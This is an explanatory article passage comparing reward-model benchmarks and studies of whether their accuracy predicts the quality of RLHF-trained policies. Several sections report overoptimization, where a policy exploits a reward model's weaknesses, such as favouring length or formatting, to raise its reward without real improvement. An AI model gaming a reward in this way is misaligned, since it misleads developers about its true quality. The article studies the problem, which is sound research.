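Frick and colleagues measure agreement with these votes in several ways. One is pairwise accuracy on the individual votes, excluding ties. For the ranking metrics, they use the reward model to pick the winner of every contest, rank the 20 models by the results, and compare this ranking with the one from the human votes using Spearman's or Kendall's coefficient. Other metrics measure whether the reward model separates the models with suitable confidence.

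A reward model can often disagree with individual human votes and still rank models much as humans do. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B agreed with only 56.6% of votes, the lowest accuracy in the table, but its ranking of the 20 models had a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with the human ranking, the highest of any ordinary reward model. Its mistakes on single answers apparently cancelled out over the many contests each model took part in. PPE also includes a baseline that prefers the longer answer. This baseline agreed with 59.8% of votes, and three of the nine reward models that Frick and colleagues later used for training agreed with fewer.

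The other half of PPE has 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, from tests of general knowledge, mathematics, science, Python programming and instruction following. For each prompt, one of four language models wrote 32 answers, and an automatic check marked each one right or wrong. The researchers removed most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were right. They measured pairwise accuracy on this half too, and the area under the ROC curve, which shows how well the reward model's scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

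PPE also draws a best-of-K curve for each reward model. For every K from 1 to 32, it takes K of the answers at random, selects the one the reward model scores highest, and records how often that answer is right. A good reward model's curve rises with K because a larger pool is more likely to contain a right answer. But the pool is also more likely to contain a wrong answer that the reward model overrates, so the curve can peak and then fall, which is overoptimization without any training. With answers from Claude 3 Haiku, InternLM2-7B-Reward reached an average peak of 56.5% correct but fell to 46.2% at K = 32. PPE records the peak, the final value and the average squared gap from perfect selection.

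### Nine reward models and nine policies

The experiment that sets PPE apart from RMB, and from the best-of-N check in VL-RewardBench, involved training policies and asking people about them. It had four steps:

1. Frick and colleagues collected 8,000 prompts, of which 7,000 came from Chatbot Arena and the rest from two of the test sets. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each.
2. Each of nine reward models scored all 128,000 answers. Its favourite answer to a prompt became the chosen one. The rejected answer was the one at a randomly drawn rank, and the draw was the same for every reward model.
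3. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on each of the nine sets of pairs, which gave nine policies that differed only in the reward model behind them.
4. From 10 to 16 September 2024, Chatbot Arena visitors compared these policies with one another and with three unmodified Llama models. They cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model was which.

| Reward model | Accuracy on human votes (%) | Spearman, ranking of 20 models | Accuracy on verified answers (%) | Policy's Arena score |
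|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 0.93 | 69 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6 | 0.91 | 62 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1 | 0.76 | 60 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1 | 0.69 | 64 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6 | 0.89 | 61 | 1189 |
| *None (untrained starting model)* | – | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4 | 0.88 | 61 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 0.95 | 56 | 1173 |
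| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0 | 0.76 | 63 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3 | 0.86 | 61 | 1172 |

The best policy scored 44 points above the worst, which means it would win about 56% of contests between them. Each score has a margin of error of about ±10 points, so four of the nine reward models produced no detectable improvement over the starting model. One of those four, Nemotron, was by far the largest reward model in the experiment.

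Accuracy on human votes was the best predictor of the Arena scores. The correctness measurements predicted them somewhat less well, and mathematics was the most predictive of their five subjects. The Spearman and Kendall ranking metrics had almost no correlation with the results. Frick and colleagues suggest that accuracy does better because it tests individual preferences, whereas a ranking averages over them. The training set-up supports this, since each reward model had to choose among 16 answers from the same model, and knowing which of 20 models is best does not help with that choice. LMArena's blog post about the benchmark, *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, suggests that accuracy may be suitable for choosing a reward model for training, and Spearman correlation for choosing a judge to rank models.

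Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.77 between PPE and the Arena scores. It rose to 0.80 when they scored each reward model mainly by its weakest prompt categories instead of its average. Their explanation is that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area during training. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena scores.

### How much nine policies can show

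The paper gives no confidence interval, but with nine points the standard formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.22 to 0.95 around a correlation of 0.77. The increase to 0.80 is far too small to be meaningful by itself, and the near-zero result for ranking metrics is compatible with a true correlation as high as 0.66.

The result also depends heavily on the two Athene reward models. Recalculating from the table gives a correlation of 0.71 between overall accuracy on human votes and Arena score, so the 0.77 presumably refers to a particular group of prompts or a combination. Across the seven other reward models, the correlation is only 0.28. Evan Frick, the lead author of PPE, also led the work on Athene, and Wang notes that Athene may have been trained on the same kind of data that PPE uses for testing. The votes were blind, so there is no reason to doubt that people preferred the Athene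 policies. But if training on Chatbot Arena data helped the Athene reward models both score well on the benchmark and train better policies, the correlation would be high for a reason that doesn't apply to other reward models.

Frick and colleagues drew the benchmark's human votes and most of the training prompts from the same pool of 50,000 Chatbot Arena votes, and Arena visitors then judged the policies. This makes the results more relevant to a developer who wants to please Arena visitors than to one training a medical assistant, for example. Arena visitors may also reward style, so they repeated the analysis with Arena scores adjusted for length and formatting. The top five policies kept their order, the correlations for human votes fell slightly, and those for verified answers did not change.

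Accuracy was also chosen as the best predictor after many comparisons. The human-vote analysis covers seven metrics in seven categories of prompt, and the correctness analysis adds five metrics on five test sets. That makes 74 correlations calculated from the same nine policies, and some will be high by luck. Because this experiment was used to choose accuracy, it can't also test that choice, but an experiment with new reward models could.

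The negative result for RewardBench also needs careful interpretation. Frick and colleagues selected popular, recent reward models that did well on RewardBench because they expected these to be the hardest to tell apart. Such models differ little in RewardBench score, and factors unrelated to quality can easily outweigh those differences. One known factor is that Skywork's preference data overlapped with RewardBench's prompts. Two of the nine reward models came from Skywork, and the policies for both finished in the bottom four. The experiment is reasonable evidence that RewardBench could no longer rank the leading reward models of September 2024, which is consistent with the results of Ivison and colleagues and of RMB. It does not show that a low RewardBench score is a good sign, or that RewardBench could not separate strong reward models from weak ones.

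Frick and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They tested only nine reward models because training the policies and collecting votes is expensive, and they say their results cover only one starting model and one training method, DPO. PPO gives a policy more opportunity to find answers that the reward model overrates, so the peak and final values of the best-of-K curves, which predicted little here, might matter more under PPO. They also accept that developers could train on the benchmark's data, but say they can collect new votes at any time and add new test sets to the correctness half.

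### Use since 2024

Both benchmarks appeared at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference, and researchers soon adopted them as standard tests. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, evaluated LLM judges with 7 billion parameters on RMB, the two halves of PPE and the original RewardBench:

| Judge | PPE, verified answers | PPE, human votes | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompted | 56.7 | 60.4 | 71.4 |
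| CompassJudger-2-7B | 58.0 | 64.8 | 76.5 |
| RM-R1 (Qwen2.5-7B) | 62.0 | 65.2 | 72.9 |
| S2J-Qwen2.5-7B | 65.5 | 64.3 | 74.8 |

Judges trained for the task did better than the prompted model, but none scored above 65.2% on human votes. In 2024, Athene-RM-70B had reached 66.6%, and the best combination of large LLM judges had reached 68.6%. Each label in the human-vote half of PPE is one visitor's vote, and visitors often disagree, so the highest achievable score is probably well below 100%. Sun and colleagues define judging as a choice between two answers, so their RMB scores probably leave out the best-of-N test and are not comparable with the 2024 leaderboard, which averages the pairwise and best-of-N tests.

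They also used PPE to examine why judges fail. On problems that a judge could solve by itself, it still picked the wrong answer in 14% to 37% of cases. Their method, S2J, rewards the judge during training for solving the problem correctly as well as for reaching the right verdict. This cut the starting model's failure rate of 37.3% by 16.2 percentage points.

Wang has two reservations about PPE's correctness half, neither of which applies to the human votes. The first is that developers could raise their scores by training reward models on checked answers from the same test sets. The second is that where an automatic check exists, developers can use it directly in reinforcement learning and may not need a reward model. Automatic checks miss some right answers, which weakens the second reservation. Wang gives the example of a check that rejects "180 minutes" when the expected answer is "3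 hours".

RewardBench 2 (Malik et al.) also keeps the best-of-N format. In most of its categories, a reward model must score one right answer above three wrong ones, so random scores earn 25% instead of 50%. The paper cites RMB for its analysis of best-of-N selection and PPE for its analysis of RLHF training. It also tests whether its own benchmark scores track results in both uses, with PPO as the training method.

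## Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

Reward models that get most preference pairs wrong train bad policies, and a more accurate reward model is usually the better choice for best-of-N. But among reasonably accurate reward models, accuracy predicts the quality of the PPO-trained policy much less well. Much of the evidence comes from simulations, which don't require human votes.

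### Ten reward models, each taken as the truth

In these simulations, one reward model, the gold model, stands in for true human preference. Other reward models, called proxies, approximate it imperfectly, and the gold model scores the policies trained on the proxies. Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced the method in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They acknowledged that it leaves out one source of error, the gap between the labels people give and what they want.

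In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) used the method to test accuracy itself. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on about 105,000 preference pairs. For each model, they randomly swapped the labels on a different share of the pairs. They then used each model as the gold model with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairings. A proxy's accuracy was how often it agreed with the gold model on RewardBench's pairs.

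The quantity to predict was policy regret, the quality lost by training on the proxy instead of the gold model. It runs from 0 for the best policy within a given KL distance of the starting model to 1 for the worst. Nobody can find the best policy exactly, so Wen and colleagues estimated the loss with a "normalised drop ratio":

NDR = (proxy-trained policy − starting policy) / (gold-trained policy − starting policy)

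All the quantities are average scores from the gold model. Despite the name, a higher ratio is better. If the starting policy scores 2, the gold-trained policy 6 and the proxy-trained policy 5, the ratio is 0.75, so training on the proxy produced three quarters of the gain from training on the gold model.

The Spearman correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.753 for best-of-N, with N set to 1,280, and 0.610 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call this a "weak positive correlation" in their abstract, which understates it, since Liu and colleagues called RM-Bench's correlation of 0.55 moderate. In their slides for *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, they describe accuracy as "useful but limited", which fits the figures better. Proxies with similar accuracy often produced policies of quite different quality. The mean reciprocal rank of the policy from the most accurate proxy was 0.63 for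 best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO. A policy that always came second of nine would get 0.5, and one placed at random would get 0.31.

The PPO figure is also less certain than its three decimal places suggest. Wen and colleagues tested different KL penalties on the same reward models. The run without a penalty, nominally the same as the main experiment, gave a correlation of 0.484, while penalties of 0.05 and 0.1 gave 0.669 and 0.627. The 90 pairings also come from only ten reward models, so they are far from independent.

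Swapping labels also creates large differences in quality, which are easy to detect. In another version, the reward models differed only in how much data they were trained on, so they agreed closely. Accuracy predicted best-of-N results much less well for these models than for reward models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Choosing among the top few models on a leaderboard is more like comparing the models that agreed closely.

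### Which test pairs predict best?

The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's results depends on the prompts in the accuracy test. As GPT-4o reworded a larger share of them, the correlation fell steadily for PPO but was less affected for best-of-N. With best-of-N, results on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics pairs and 0.29 with accuracy on chat pairs. With PPO, the correlation for mathematics pairs was only 0.15, possibly because training on one kind of prompt changes the policy's answers to others.

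The quality of the answers also mattered. Accuracy on pairs of a middling answer and a poor one best predicted best-of-N results, while accuracy on pairs of a very good answer and a middling one best predicted PPO results. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO moves the policy further than best-of-N does, to the point where most answers are good and the reward model has to rank good answers against each other.

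Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-N and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. These gains are smaller than the variation between samples of test answers. With a fixed total number of answers, more answers per prompt usually helped more than more prompts did. But with a fixed number of human comparisons, the advantage faded quickly for best-of-N and was negligible for PPO. These results give some support to the longer lists of answers in RMB and PPE, though longer lists take more work to label.

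### How noise turns into overoptimization

Wen and colleagues explain the link between accuracy and overoptimization with a simple model:

reward = true quality + independent noise

Both parts follow normal distributions. Choosing high-scoring answers favours those that are good and those whose noise happens to be positive. If quality and noise vary equally, an answer scoring 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point better than average, and the other point is luck. In general, the real share of the apparent gain is

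variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

Wen and colleagues solved for accuracy numerically, but it can also be calculated directly as 1 − arctan(s)/π, where s is the standard deviation of the noise divided by the standard deviation of quality.

| Noise relative to quality (s) | Pairwise accuracy | Real share of the apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85% | 80% |
| 1 | 75% | 50% |
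| 2 | 65% | 20% |

The best argument for caring about accuracy is that, in this model, raising it from 75% to 85% increases the real share of the gain from a half to four fifths.

The model also predicts that true quality keeps rising as selection grows stronger, though more slowly than the reward. The experiments only sometimes matched this. As best-of-N selection grew stronger, gold scores hardly fell when the gold model was the one trained on unaltered labels, but they fell noticeably for nearly every proxy when it was the one trained with 15% of labels swapped. This happened even though some pairings in the two cases had similar accuracies.

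Such a decline requires errors that get worse among the highest-scoring answers, so independent normal noise cannot cause it. A reward model that gives ever more credit for length makes such errors, and pairwise accuracy can easily miss them. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) summarizes Gao, Schulman and Hilton's results as showing that larger reward models and more training data reduce overoptimization but do not eliminate it.

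### The "accuracy paradox"

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, which appeared in the same month as Wen and colleagues' paper, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) made the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than the most accurate ones. They used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, to write long answers to factual questions. Separate reward models, built on a text model called Longformer, scored relevance, factuality and completeness. The researchers trained these reward models for different numbers of steps, which gave accuracies of 49–69% for relevance, 64–77% for factuality and 44–70% for completeness. For all three qualities and every size of T5, the best policy came from a reward model in the middle of the accuracy range.

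The evidence that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones is weak. Three further reward models graded the policies, with accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, hardly better than the best ones used for training. A policy could therefore look worse because the grader was wrong. Chen and colleagues also picked the best result from many combinations of reward model and training length. Even if accuracy had no effect, the best result would rarely come from the most accurate reward model. They present the results as surface plots and don't give a numerical range for "moderate" accuracy.

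The explanation differs by task. The reward models that trained the best policies gave more variable rewards than the most accurate ones for relevance and completeness, but less variable rewards for factuality. Their policies stayed closer to the starting model than those trained with the most accurate reward models for relevance, but moved further from it for factuality and completeness. The experiment is a reason to try more than one reward model, but not to prefer a less accurate one.

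### Correct rankings with gaps too small to learn from

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a better-founded reason why a less accurate reward model can win. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while PPO and related methods also respond to the gaps between them. Suppose a policy writes three answers equally often, and A is truly better than B, which is better than C. One reward model ranks all three correctly with tiny gaps, and another puts A far ahead but swaps B and C:

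| Answer | Accurate model's score | Push | Less accurate model's score | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | +0.007 | 0.90 | +0.167 |
| B | 0.50 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.100 |
| C | 0.48 | −0.007 | 0.20 | −0.067 |

The push sets how strongly a basic policy-gradient step favours or discourages an answer. It is the answer's probability multiplied by the difference between its score and the policy's average score. The second model ranks only two of the three pairs correctly, but its push towards A is 25 times as large. Best-of-3 would pick A with either model. Razin and colleagues point out that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N.

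They measure the gaps by reward variance, the average squared difference between an answer's score and the policy's mean score, taken over the answers the policy is likely to write. In the example, it is about 0.0003 for the accurate model and 0.127 for the other. They prove that the time a policy needs to improve by a set amount has a lower bound proportional to variance^(−1/3), so the bound is ten times longer when the variance is a thousand times smaller. The bound applies to improvement in true quality as well as in reward. They also prove that, for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with an almost completely inaccurate one.

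To test this, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM as the gold model and Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, as the policy. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the gold model's scores without changing its rankings. They put all the scores on a common scale to make their variances comparable.

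| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold model with small gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Policies trained with the perfectly accurate reward model improved in true quality much more slowly than those trained with less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

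These correlations come from six reward models, including one built to be accurate and slow. The other five rank the same on reward variance as on accuracy on the policy's own answers, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations for ordinary reward models. It does show that accuracy on other models' answers, which most benchmarks measure, can be misleading, since it gives nearly the opposite ranking. Wen and colleagues, however, found no consistent benefit from testing on the policy's own answers, perhaps because their reward models differed in the amount of label noise and not in whose answers they had learned from.

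High variance helps most early in training. With more training, true quality levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models than under the gold model, and sometimes fell.

Variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so the best reward model can differ from policy to policy. For example, two reward models might each give a high score to a different good answer and the same low score to everything else. A policy that almost never writes the first answer will learn almost nothing from the first reward model, but may learn quickly from the second. Razin and colleagues tested four public reward models, with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9, and found that the one that helped most varied with the starting policy. The lowest-scoring one had the highest variance for every policy and raised its own reward the most, but true quality did not rise to match because the reward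 model was inaccurate.

### RewardBench 2 and the policy's family

Malik and colleagues tested both uses of a reward model on a larger scale for RewardBench 2. For best-of-N, they had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers from an early version of Tülu 3 8B, on seven evaluations including mathematics, code and factual knowledge. The correlation between the RewardBench 2 score and the average result was 0.87. This is much firmer evidence than the small validations of 2024 because it covers so many reward models, but it applies to a fairly weak policy. The researchers rejected stronger policies because too many of the 16 answers were correct for the choice among them to matter much.

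They then trained the same Tülu model with PPO on 17 reward models. Its average over nine evaluations was 54.1 before training. Five of the 17 show the pattern:

| Reward model built on | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 average | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tülu | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Skywork and Tülu | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
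| Tülu 3 8B | Skywork only | 67.1 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Tülu only | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Tülu, labels flipped | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The top-scoring reward model was the best at picking answers but hardly improved the policy. Malik and colleagues attribute this to lineage, meaning that the reward model and the policy came from different families of trained models. The two families, Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct, are built on the same Llama base model, so sharing a base model was not enough. Preference data with different prompts from those used in PPO also hurt, though less. The lineage finding rests on three Llama-based reward models, but those three also took the top three places of the 17 on RM-Bench, on PPE's verified answers and on the original RewardBench, so choosing by any of those scores would have led to the same poor choice.

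Nine of the reward models matched the policy in both respects and had not learned from flipped labels. Their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, yet their policies finished within 1.2 points of one another, much like the four policies of Ivison and colleagues. Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and policy score, calculated from the published results, is 0.72. Without the worst reward model, it falls to 0.21. Developers can therefore use the benchmark to identify a terrible reward model, but not to pick the best one for PPO. Malik and colleagues advise developers to use a high-scoring reward model's recipe to train one from their own policy's model family, instead of using the high-scoring model itself.

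### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later research has looked for benchmarks that better predict training results. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compares benchmark designs by how well they track overoptimization. It recommends pairs that differ in little besides correctness, several comparisons per prompt, and answers from a variety of models. It also finds that a benchmark fitted too closely to overoptimization predicts some downstream results less well, and so advises against making tracking overoptimization the only goal.

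A benchmark can predict policy results much better when it matches the task. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built CARB, which tests knowledge and values from ten cultures. They trained policies on 17 reward models using GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt. CARB accuracy explained over 60% of the variation in the policies' results on cultural tasks, while M-RewardBench, a translated version of RewardBench, explained less than 10%. The starting policy was again Tülu 3 8B and the reward models had varied base models, so a benchmark can still predict policy results when the base models differ. GPT-4o helped write CARB's prompts and graded most of the policies' answers, which may have raised the correlation.

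Two LLM judges with similar accuracy can train policies that perform very differently. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-14B with RRM-32B, a specialised judge. Their accuracies were within a point of each other on RewardBench 2, on PPE's human votes and on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences. *R-Align* then used each judge to train Qwen3-8B with PPO. The reward rose in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

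Lai and colleagues trace the difference to the reasons the judges gave. A judge may correctly prefer a sympathetic answer but cite its bullet points as the reason, and a policy trained on such verdicts could learn to write bullet points. On HelpSteer3, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had reasons that didn't match a reference explanation, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. The share of pairs with both a correct verdict and a matching reason had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with policy results across the three benchmarks, while accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.38.

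The low correlations for accuracy depend heavily on RRM-32B. Among the six other judges with published policy results, the correlation between accuracy and the policy's average works out at 0.65 to 0.81. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference explanations and decided whether the judges' reasons matched them, so the new measure partly rewards reasoning like Gemini's. Even so, one collapse among equally accurate judges is a serious problem for a developer choosing between them.

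By 2026, correlation with the trained policy's performance had become an accepted test of a benchmark, and the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists it among the requirements for a good one. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can adapt to individual users, reports a higher correlation with both best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks. As with CARB and *R-Align*, however, the researchers who proposed the new measure also ran the comparison that favored it.

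### When a program can check the answer

Training directly on automatic checks, which Zhilin Wang mentioned as an alternative to reward models, is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the code against tests, then gives a reward, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lai and colleagues describe RLHF as still indispensable for subjective tasks, where no such program exists.

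An automatic check removes most of the inaccuracy in the reward, but the reward can still vary too little for the policy to learn much from it. If a policy solves a problem with probability p, the variance of a 0-or-1 reward is p(1 − p). That is 0.25 when the policy succeeds half the time and about 0.01 when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts. If the policy always fails, the variance is zero and even a perfectly accurate check gives it nothing to learn from.

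Developers also train LLM judges with RLVR, rewarding them when their verdict matches the known label. When Lai and colleagues did this with Qwen3-14B, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with mismatched reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. The policy trained with the new judge averaged 59.4, compared with 59.1 for the policy trained with the original. Rewarding the judge only when both the verdict and the reason were right raised its accuracy to 76.3% and the policy's average to 61.7.
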